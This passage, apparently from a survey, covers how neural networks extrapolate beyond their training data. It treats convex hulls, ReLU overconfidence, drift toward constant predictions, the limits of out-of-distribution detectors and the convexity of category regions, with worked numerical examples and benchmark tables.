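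Accurate prediction outside the training region is also possible in theory. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that a method can extrapolate stably for certain functions with infinitely many inputs, and that its error keeps shrinking at a steady rate as it uses more terms. The functions have to meet strict conditions, and nobody has shown that image categories meet them.

### Activations and curved surfaces

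One objection to the hull argument is that a network doesn't classify pixels directly. The last hidden layer of Yousefzadeh's CIFAR-10 network has 64 activations. In that layer, all the test images were still outside the hull, but replacing each one with the nearest point in the hull no longer changed the accuracy. For 78.3% of the test images, the hull was closer than the decision boundary. The training images that made up the nearest point had the same label as the test image 78% of the time, compared with 27% in pixel space.

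One exception was a test picture of a bird between parallel wires, which was unlike any training image. Its activations were 2.14 units from the hull of the training activations and only 0.37 from the decision boundary. After Yousefzadeh erased the wires, the distance to the hull fell to 0.61 and the distance to the boundary rose to 1.23. This suggests that distance from the hull reflects unfamiliarity better when measured in activations than in pixels, although the evidence comes from a single network.

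Another objection is that photographs occupy a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the input space. A circle in a plane is a simple example, since each point on it has two coordinates but can move only along the curve. The hull of any finite set of training points on the circle is a polygon, and every other point of the circle lies outside it. But with 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, a new point is never more than 0.000005 outside the polygon, and along the circle it lies between two nearby training points.

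Balestriero and colleagues anticipated part of this. They sampled points from a winding curve and found that the number of samples needed to keep new points in the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. Their result is correct, but it concerns the hull, not the distance to the nearest examples along the curve. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reconciles the two views by suggesting that most predictions are close to interpolation along the manifold but extrapolation by the hull definition.

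Changing how inputs are represented can also turn extrapolation into interpolation. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested it from π to 3π. The error was 155.9% when the input was x itself, but 0.3% when it was the pair (sin x, cos x), because the pair places old and new inputs on the same circle. A logarithm would not do this, since it squeezes large values together but leaves them outside the training range.

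Representing x as a point on a circle works only if the function repeats. A certain polynomial differs from sin(x) by less than 1.1% on the training interval but diverges widely from it outside. Choosing the representation therefore requires an assumption about how the function continues. Choosing whether to classify by colour or by shape requires a similar assumption when the two always agree in the training data.

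### Language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number that serves only to identify it. The average of the numbers 200 and 400 is 300, but token 300 may have nothing to do with tokens 200 and 400, so the hull of a training text has no useful meaning. A model's activations do have a hull, but it depends on the model and the layer.

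Counting sequences doesn't help much either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, so most long prompts are new as a whole, even though nearly all their words and many of their phrases occur in the training text. *Contextures* argues that such large training sets are very unlikely to lack anything that appears in a test, so only the proportions of familiar kinds of text need to be studied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is less optimistic, because a deployed model also encounters new tools, laws, dialects and styles of instruction, and its own answers can affect which inputs come next.

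Researchers have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" for language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes this partly to the lack of a natural probability model for language. Better measurements of the text alone also can't account for shifts that depend on unrecorded variables. For example, the same sentence might be sincere from one writer and sarcastic from another. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, separate the part of a shift that depends on such variables from the observable part. The usual corrections handle only the observable part, so Lin and colleagues calculate how bad performance could get for a given strength of the unrecorded variables.

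In practice, researchers use substitutes, the strictest of which is exact membership. In one experiment, *LMD3* (2024) counts a text as in-distribution only if it comes directly from the training collection of about 3.5 billion sequences. This is easy to check, but it classes almost every real question as out-of-distribution, much as the convex hull test does with photographs.

A more graded substitute is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

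perplexity = exp(−(ln P₁ + … + ln P_N) / N),

where P_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. There is a risk of circularity, because the model itself decides what is unfamiliar. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this with OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's short word sequences occurred in that text, and the study's main conclusions held when it used those counts instead. Even so, a prompt in ordinary English can describe a completely new task and still have low perplexity.

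Other researchers create the shift themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adds typos to a chosen share of the words. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change how the text splits into tokens. For larger models, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) keeps the task the same but changes a detail of the prompt, such as replacing the dollar sign in a question about prices with a lira sign. These changes lowered accuracy, but nobody can be sure that the altered prompts are rare in the training text.

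### The definition used from here on

From here on, extrapolation means giving an answer for an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that the training distribution produces rarely or never. The definition refers to kinds of input rather than exact inputs because even an ordinary photograph almost never recurs pixel for pixel. An input can be rare because a relevant feature is outside its usual range or because familiar features appear in a new combination. A change in how inputs should be labeled is a separate problem, because it moves the intended boundary even if the inputs stay the same.

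This definition counts gaps inside the hull as extrapolation, but not new photographs that closely resemble the training images. It also applies to text, which has no useful hull. In tests by Zeni and colleagues, errors tracked the density of training data but not hull membership. The definition's main weakness is that whether an input is rare depends on how we describe it. A photograph of a white cat on snow may have unusual pixel values even though the cat is ordinary.

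## What networks predict far from their training data

The simplest way to leave the training data is to keep going in one direction. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t gives points t·x along a ray away from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each. A ray that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so it passes through only finitely many regions and stays in the last one, where the network follows a single linear formula.

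Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this means for confidence. On the last piece, the logit of category i has the form

f_i(t·x) = s_i·t + a_i,

where the slope s_i and the constant a_i don't depend on t. The gap between two logits with different slopes grows in proportion to t, so softmax gives the category with the largest slope a probability that approaches 1.

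The earlier network with the scores f1 = 2x1 + x2 and f2 = x1 + 3x2 has only one linear piece, so the effect starts at once. At (4, 1) the scores are 9 and 7, and the confidence is 0.88. Multiplying the input by ten, to (40, 10), raises the scores to 90 and 70. The gap between them grows from 2 to 20, and the confidence rises to about two billionths below 1.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units. It doesn't apply if two categories have identical weights in the formula of the last piece, but that would be very unusual after normal training. The result holds for almost every direction. The ray through (2, 1) is an exception because it runs along the decision boundary, so the confidence at (20, 10) is still 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the input can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded.

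Hein and colleagues also tested the effect by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. But when the researchers cut the values back to that range, where the theorem doesn't apply, the networks still wrongly gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

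Far from its training data, a radial basis function network gives each of K categories a probability of about 1/K. It computes each category's score as a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ·distance²), where each distance is measured from a different training input. When an input is far from all of the training inputs, every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal.

### How the last formula continues a curve

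Hein's proof doesn't show how far out the last piece begins. Keyulu Xu and colleagues address this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) for networks that predict a number. They prove that the output along any ray from the origin approaches a straight line, with a deviation that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which is so wide that its weights barely move during training. In experiments with ordinary networks, the output was almost perfectly linear just outside the training data.

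A network can therefore continue a linear relationship correctly. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that it does so under the same assumptions if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. On a curved relationship, its error can grow with distance from the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network should continue roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30.

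Smooth units change the shape of the error. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models, goes flat on one side and rises on the other. The trained GELU network grew in both directions because it contained units facing both ways. At x = 200 its output was about 1,100, while the correct answer is 40,000.

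Layer normalisation can stop the growth. This operation subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling a very large input nearly doubles all the weighted sums in the first layer, and the division then cancels the doubling. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such operation, anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network, keeps the expected output within a fixed limit for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow forever. In their tests with ordinary networks of two 128-unit layers, the plain versions continued whatever trend the data had at its edge, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. (Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, divides by numbers fixed during training, so it has no such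 effect.)

Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, so the argument about endless growth doesn't apply to them. But a limited output can still be confident. If the gap between two logits levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 0.99995.

### Drift toward a constant answer

Most unfamiliar inputs are not enormous. A blurred photograph or a pencil sketch has pixel values in the usual range. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied inputs of this kind and found almost the opposite of growing confidence. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions became more like each other and moved toward the optimal constant solution, the single answer c that minimises the average training loss

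(L(c, y₁) + … + L(c, y_N)) / N

over the labels y₁ to y_N, with no access to the inputs. Its form depends on the loss.

| Loss | What the network predicts | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each category | Each category's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | A number | The average training target |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A bell curve, given by its mean and spread | The mean and spread of all the training labels |

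For ten equally common categories, the optimal constant solution under cross-entropy assigns each a probability of 0.1, which gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

The team trained convolutional networks and a small transformer on eight datasets, using these three losses for different tasks. The data included everyday photographs, household objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The test sets differed from the training data in many ways, such as added noise, sketches instead of photographs, patients from another country, or subtypes of animal missing from training.

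Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a set of test images was by running both the test images and the training images through a separate network trained on ImageNet. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations in that network. The score was the average probability the classifier gave that a test image came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the optimal constant solution, regardless of the loss or the type of network.

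The networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted a larger spread as the inputs became stranger. This rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink toward zero on such inputs.

The evidence has some gaps. The score measures how easy two sets are to tell apart, not how hard the new one is to classify, so a test set containing only one common type of training image would score high and still be easy to classify. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only test reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection may explain part of the drift in that dataset. Most importantly, the test inputs still belonged to the training categories, so the results are only indirect evidence about new kinds of objects.

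### How the constants take over

Kang and colleagues propose the following mechanism:

1. After training, the weights of the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions in activation space, and the activations of training images lie mostly along these directions.
2. The activations of an unfamiliar image lie further outside them, so its weighted sums are smaller.
3. The loss of size builds up from layer to layer.
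4. The offsets that each layer adds are the same for every input, so they account for more and more of the result.
5. The output that the offsets produce on their own is close to the optimal constant solution.

Suppose, for example, that a network's last layer takes two activations, h1 and h2, and computes the scores f1 = h1 + 1.39 and f2 = −h1. Suppose also that 80% of the training labels are category 1. When h1 is 0, the constant 1.39, which is ln 4, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A familiar input with activations (4, 0) gets scores of 5.39 and −4, and a confidence of 0.9999. An unfamiliar input with activations (0.1, 4) has an activation vector about as long, but most of that length is along h2, which doesn't affect the scores. Its scores are 1.49 and −0.1, so its confidence is 0.83, close to the share of category 1 in the training labels.

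The researchers checked these steps in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stronger rotation or noise made the weighted sums of the later layers smaller and moved more of the activations outside the directions with large weights. When the researchers set the weighted sums of a late layer to zero, leaving only the offsets, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern for sketches and artistic renditions, and so did smaller networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither.

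There is also a partial theoretical explanation. In a simplified network without offsets in the hidden layers, sufficient depth and width push each layer toward weights that respond to almost a single direction, so most activations from unfamiliar inputs have little effect. The theory is weaker on whether the final offset matches the optimal constant solution. That offset depends only on the labels of the training examples with the smallest score margin, so it matches only if those labels have roughly the same mix as the whole training set.

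The mechanism also suggests that the drift should fail when a change to the input strengthens the features that the network responds to. Adversarial changes do this, and adversarial digits did produce larger activations than ordinary ones and predictions further from the constant solution. The other exception came from a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions toward the constant solution, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away, toward higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

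Even where the drift occurs, it can stop far short of the constant solution. For a CIFAR-10 network, the constant solution would give a confidence of 0.1. Hein and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.95 on ordinary test images, 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. Confidence was lower on all the unfamiliar images, but it fell less on the noise than on the photographs.

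### Size and direction

The apparent conflict between growing confidence and drift toward a constant answer comes mostly from differences in the inputs. Hein's theorem keeps the direction of the input fixed and increases its size. In Kang's experiments, the size stays roughly normal, and the activations turn away from the directions that matter to the later layers. Rocha and colleagues argue that each result holds in its own setting, partly because softmax probabilities can't grow without limit. That limit alone doesn't resolve the conflict, because a confidence near 1 is very different from the constant solution's 0.1 for ten balanced categories.

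Both effects appear in the two-activation example. The unfamiliar activations (0.1, 4) give a confidence of 0.83. If the input grows until the activations reach (10, 400), the scores become 11.39 and −10, and the confidence is almost 1. The weights still respond to only a small part of the activations, but that part has grown a hundredfold while the offsets have stayed the same.

| Input | Linear continuation | Drift toward the constant solution |
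|---|---|---|
| A noisy photograph with normal pixel values | No prediction, because the input isn't large | Lower confidence as noise hides the learned features, unless the noise imitates one |
| A new kind of object | No prediction, for the same reason | Lower confidence if the object lacks the learned features, but not if it shares them |
| An image with every value multiplied by 1,000 | Confidence near 1 in a ReLU network without layer normalisation | No reliable prediction, because even a weak response becomes large |

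The prediction for new objects is the least precise, because nobody can say in advance which features they share with the training categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. A dog might share some of the features that separate trucks from cars, so the network could confidently call it a truck.

### A constant answer that abstains

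Since the loss determines the optimal constant solution, engineers can sometimes choose a loss that makes this solution a safe answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each option, which was +1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The program then chooses the option with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common categories, a blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

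0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The constant solution is therefore −3.5 for each category and 0 for abstaining, and a network whose outputs drift toward it will abstain. If a familiar image belongs to a category with probability p, choosing that category scores 5p − 4 on average. The program should therefore answer only if p is above 0.8.

On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, the reward networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. They earned about as much reward as ordinary classifiers on familiar images and increasingly more on unfamiliar ones. The ordinary classifiers never abstained, but they were a weak comparison because abstaining was never the correct answer in their training. An ordinary classifier can also be made to abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The researchers used a version of this as an upper limit, with confidences adjusted on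 the unfamiliar test images themselves, and it earned somewhat more than the reward networks. The researchers don't present their method as the best available.

The safe outcome also depends on the rewards and the data. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.1, a blind guess would earn 0.01 on average, and the constant solution would be to guess. The same happens with the original rewards if one category makes up 85% of the training examples, because always choosing that category earns 0.25 on average. The method does not protect against inputs for which the drift fails, such as adversarial images.

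### When extrapolation can be exact

A network that abstains avoids an error but doesn't give the right answer. Rocha and colleagues argue that a network can be exactly right beyond its training data only if it can represent the true rule exactly and the data show which of the rules it can represent is the true one.

A ReLU network can represent |x|, which is two straight lines that meet at zero, and it can continue both lines correctly if the training range includes the corner. It can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if the training data covers only three of them, it doesn't show where the other 47 are. For x², more data doesn't help with distant inputs, because no finite ReLU network can represent the curve.

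A network can label inputs correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose an input belongs to a category whenever x² is greater than 4, and a network has learned x² − 4 as its score between −3 and 3. Beyond that range the network continues along straight lines, so its scores are all wrong, but it still labels every input correctly because the scores stay positive. Straight lines would mislabel many distant inputs under a rule such as "sin(x) is positive", because the correct label keeps changing.

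The second condition fails if two rules agree throughout the training range. The sine curve and its matching polynomial were one such pair. Aguilar and colleagues also compare x² with 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay fairly close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. For n noisy measurements within the training range, Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can guarantee picking the right rule with a probability above

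Φ(√n·ε / (2σ)),

where ε is the typical difference between the rules, σ is the size of the noise and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 69% for 100 measurements but practically 100% for 10,000. Enough precise data can therefore settle the question in principle. Training may still fail to find the right continuation, as it did for the sine curve, where the data had no noise at all.

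Choosing suitable features in advance can help, but it may not be enough if the model doesn't continue straight lines beyond its training data. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict how long planets take to orbit their stars, using 1,881 planets within half the Earth-Sun distance of their star, and tested them on 481 planets further out. Kepler's third law, which relates the orbital period to the distance and the star's mass, is linear in the logarithms of these quantities. A network given the raw numbers had an error of 79.0%, and one given the logarithms still had an error of 60.9%. Linear regression on the logarithms, which does continue straight lines, had an error of 3.8%.

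They found a similar benefit in image classification. A network learned to recognise tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals, then classified samples from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently. The network's AUROC, here the chance that a random tumour image scores higher than a random normal one, was 0.998 on the original hospitals and 0.754 on the new one. Converting all the images to a common staining colour raised the AUROC on the new hospital to 0.984, and standardising each image's colour channels worked as well. A fixed random change of colours lowered it to 0.631.

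Transforming only some inputs correctly can produce larger errors than transforming none, as happened in an artificial task with four interacting periodic inputs. One way to choose features is to test the candidates on data held back from just beyond the training range, where their predictions begin to differ. In 300 trials with a sine curve, this test always picked the right features, while a test on data from within the range did so 81.3% of the time. The method requires some data from outside the training range.

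A model will therefore not always be wrong about an unfamiliar input. Rocha and colleagues illustrate this with a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from its centre. Given the right family of rules, the training data determined the correct answer for 56.3% of the distant test points. Groups of neural networks gave wrong answers for these points with high confidence, while methods that measure distance from the data rated them as the most uncertain.

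### Why a boundary between categories does not enclose the known data

Engineers often want a warning when an input is unfamiliar, but rejecting inputs with low confidence can exclude familiar inputs and let through unfamiliar ones. In the two-score network, the gap between the scores is x1 − 2·x2, and the confidence is below 0.9 wherever this gap lies between −2.2 and 2.2. A threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects a strip about two units wide along the decision boundary and accepts everything outside it, however far away. A stricter threshold only widens the strip. The rule rejects (2, 1) even if many training examples lie there, and accepts (400, 100) even if none lie anywhere near it.

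Low confidence can also mean that a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, and networks are less certain about them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested whether confidence and similar scores could distinguish such photographs from images of categories that ImageNet doesn't contain. The AUROC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

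Other methods use the activations of a late layer. One measures the feature norm, which is the length of the activation vector. If Kang's mechanism holds, the norm should be small for unfamiliar inputs. Another measures the distance from the activations to those of the training examples. Both methods can detect only differences that the network has learned to represent. For a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, a distance method separated new pictures of dogs from pictures of the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

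*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a related weakness, found by testing detectors on product photographs with coloured marks added. On pictures of metal nuts, the feature norm detected black marks better (AUROC 0.85) than blue ones (0.69), even though the blue marks look more out of place to a person. The black marks resemble the part of the picture that the classifier relies on.

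A third approach uses a separate model of the training data to estimate density, or how common an input is. Density does not account for where unfamiliar inputs come from. Suppose familiar values follow a standard bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect density model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same score. If both sources are equally common, however, 2 is about seven times more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar, and −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar. Density also depends on the units or coordinates used for the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a case in which a density model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar data as its fit to the familiar data was made worse.

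### How well current detectors work

Detectors do well on images very different from the training data and poorly on similar ones. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tests many detection methods on networks trained on ImageNet. SSB-hard contains categories that closely resemble ImageNet's, NINCO contains images checked to exclude ImageNet's categories, and the iNaturalist set contains plants. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for one network. The averages also include two other sets.

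| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.9 | 84.4 | 94.0 | 86.1 |
| Highest logit | 77.6 | 86.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 |
| Distance to nearby training activations | 75.1 | 87.7 | 96.3 | 88.9 |
| GEN, based on how spread out the probabilities are | 80.6 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 90.2 |
| ViM, a combination of activations and logits | 76.5 | 90.2 | 99.3 | 90.3 |

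A method with an average of 90 can still make many errors. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the confidence method accepted 52% of unfamiliar ones on average, and ViM accepted 36%. If 10 of every 1,000 images were unfamiliar, the confidence method would correctly reject about five of them and wrongly reject about 50 familiar images.

How well a detector works also depends on the network. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), the detector ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, achieved about 73% on SSB-hard with a ResNet-50 but only 62% with the smaller MobileNet-V2. Elaborate methods don't reliably beat simple ones. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), which compares methods on small pictures similar to the training data, a score based on confidence averaged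 80.3%, one based on all the logits 80.9%, and a widely used distance method 58.7%. A high score can also mislead if the detector has learned to recognise which collection an image comes from instead of whether its content is new. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* takes its title from this problem.

Text classifiers have the same difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested a language model that judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, confidence-based detectors failed to flag more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these datasets uses the same three labels for the same kind of task, so flagging its examples might not be useful if the model labels them correctly.

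Several groups have tried to train networks to be less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every category the same probability on noise images, and then on noise that an attack had altered to make the network as confident as possible. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on attacked noise from 1.00 to 0.11, and the error rate on ordinary test images fell slightly. But the average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was still 0.76, so the effect didn't extend to new objects.

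Outlier exposure, which trains a network on varied photographs of things outside its categories, helps it detect many new categories. But it can also make the network worse at recognising familiar things in unfamiliar conditions, and in one test it reduced accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. The two aims conflict because a useful classifier should recognise a noisy photograph of a cat, not just flag it as unusual.

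Adding a category for "anything else" works when the new objects resemble the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Larger models and more data also help, but slowly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a classifier trained on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs had an error of more than 5%, even for the largest model examined.

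Disagreement between separately trained networks becomes less useful as a sign that an input is unlike the training data as they are trained on more data of the same kind. The added data leave less doubt about which rule fits, so the networks could eventually agree on every input, including those unlike anything in training.

Models that generate outputs instead of choosing categories also need a way to flag unfamiliar inputs. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, use the term "silent extrapolation" for plausible answers to inputs outside a model's competence. They cite a weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones, which predicted mild conditions when such a storm was approaching. Their method applies to models that turn random noise into a prediction by moving it in steps along a nearly straight path.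 They add terms to the training loss that force the path to bend or change speed when the input is invalid, so a crooked path serves as the warning. They report near-perfect detection in artificial tasks, temperature forecasting and image style transfer. Unless experts can supply realistic invalid inputs for training, the method creates them by slightly altering valid ones, which gives no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs of a very different kind.

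## Categories as clusters and regions in hidden layers

Methods that flag unfamiliar inputs by the distance between activations can work only if the hidden layers place inputs of the same category close together. The earlier two-unit network maps both cats, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to the same activation point because its units respond only to the sum of the two inputs, which is 1 for either cat. A ReLU unit also removes differences among inputs that leave it off.

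Deep networks gradually group the activations for each category over many layers. An object seen under varying conditions produces a set of activations called an object manifold (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020, *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*). *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that recognises activities such as sleep from a wrist sensor. In that network, each category formed several scattered groups after the first layer and more compact ones near the end.

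To measure how compact the categories are, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, divide the spread within categories by the spread between them:

ratio = average of ‖h − μ_c‖² / average of ‖μ_c − μ‖²,

where h is the activation vector of an input from category c, μ_c is the mean for that category, and μ is the average of the category means. Suppose one unit outputs 1 and 3 for two cats, and 7 and 9 for two dogs. The category means are 2 and 8, the spread within categories is 1, the spread between them is 9, and the ratio is 0.11. It would be zero if all inputs of a category had identical activations. Correct labels don't require a low ratio. The last layer can separate categories only with flat cuts, so the earlier layers have to move each category to its own side of those cuts, but they don't have to make it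 compact.

### Finding clusters without labels

Clustering methods sort activations into groups without using labels. They always return groups, whether or not the data contain any.

| Method | How it forms clusters | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats | Categories are compact and similar in width | It divides even a uniform spread into k clusters |
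| Nearest neighbours, as in some forms of spectral clustering | Links each point to its closest neighbours and looks for groups with few links between them | A short step rarely leaves a category | Too few links break up a thinly sampled category, and too many join separate ones |
| Hierarchical clustering (Ward's method) | Starts with single points and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters | Small compact groups lie inside larger ones | It produces a tree even if the data have no levels |

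For example, if data points are spread evenly from 0 to 10, k-means with two centres divides them at 5, and with five centres it can divide them at 2, 4, 6 and 8.

All three methods also depend on the scale of each unit's activations. Take four activation points at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). The best division into two clusters separates the left pair from the right pair. If the second unit's outputs were ten times as large, the best division would separate the top pair from the bottom pair. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and offset going into a unit by ten and dividing the weights going out by ten makes this change without altering the network's outputs. Two networks that label every input identically can therefore have different clusters.

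Pictures of clusters can also mislead. Researchers often draw them with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. In the last layer of the activity network, flat cuts separate the predicted categories perfectly, but other patterns in the data also shape the t-SNE picture.

One way to check clusters is to compare them with known labels. In the supplement to the journal version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), Tětková's team clustered the activations of 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet categories in 24 ways, using four methods and asking for 10, 50 or 100 clusters. They scored each result by its agreement with the ImageNet labels and by measures that need no labels. One label-free measure, the Calinski-Harabasz score, compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. Its correlation with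 the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often clusters and labels agree on whether two images belong together, was only 0.07. The silhouette score, another label-free measure, had a correlation of 0.68 with the same index. Compactness alone can therefore be a poor sign that clusters match categories. The different numbers of clusters probably explain some of the mismatch, since ten clusters can't reproduce 100 categories.

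### Prototypes and convex regions

k-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, and a theory from psychology treats human categories similarly. In the prototype theory of Eleanor Rosch, a category has typical members, such as a robin for birds, and others count as members to the extent that they resemble them. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, roughly those that people learn early and without much instruction, form convex regions in a conceptual space with axes such as colour, size and weight. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, point to colours, tastes and vowels as categories with this property. Convexity would make concepts easier to learn, because someone who knew that two shades were red could infer that every shade between them was red too.

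The prototype theory and the convexity thesis are connected by a short proof. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if

‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖².

Multiplying out both sides gives a term ‖x‖² on each, and these cancel, leaving

2x·(q − p) < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

This condition is linear in x, so the border between p and q is a flat surface halfway between them. The points closer to p than to any other prototype are those on p's side of every such border, so they form a convex region.

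The proof works only if each category has a single prototype. If one category has prototypes at −3 and 3 and another has one at 0, the first occupies everything below −1.5 and everything above 1.5, the same two separate pieces as in the earlier one-input network. Combining concepts can also break convexity. If "red" and "round" are both convex, "red and round" is convex, but "red or round" may not be. The thesis also depends on the choice of axes, because a line that is straight with one set of axes can be curved with another.

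### Measuring convexity inside a network

Tětková and colleagues turned the thesis into two scores for a layer of a network. The Euclidean score tests straight lines:

1. Choose two inputs to which the network gives the same label.
2. Take their activations at the layer and mark ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
3. Feed each of these points through the remaining layers.
4. Calculate the share of points that get the same label, then average over many pairs.

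The graph score tests paths that follow the data, which may lie on a curved surface:

1. Link the activations of each input to those of its ten nearest neighbours.
2. Choose two inputs with the same label and find the shortest path between them along the links.
3. Calculate the share of inputs along the path, not counting the ends, that have the same label. The score is 1 if the two inputs are directly linked and 0 if no path joins them.
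4. Average over many pairs.

If a path passes through three other inputs and two of them have the right label, it scores 0.67.

The researchers applied both scores to networks trained without labels, before and after fine-tuning. To get labels from a network before fine-tuning, they trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer without changing the network itself. The table includes the graph score that random labels would give. Its last column, from the 2025 supplement, compares each category's graph score before fine-tuning with its accuracy afterward. The column gives the share of the variation in accuracy between categories that a straight-line fit explains.

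| Data | Categories | Graph score with random labels | Variation in accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Movements recorded at the wrist | 4 | 25% | 69% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 12% |
| Blood cells under a microscope | 8 | 13% | 18% |

All the networks scored well above the random baseline, and fine-tuning generally raised both scores. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after.

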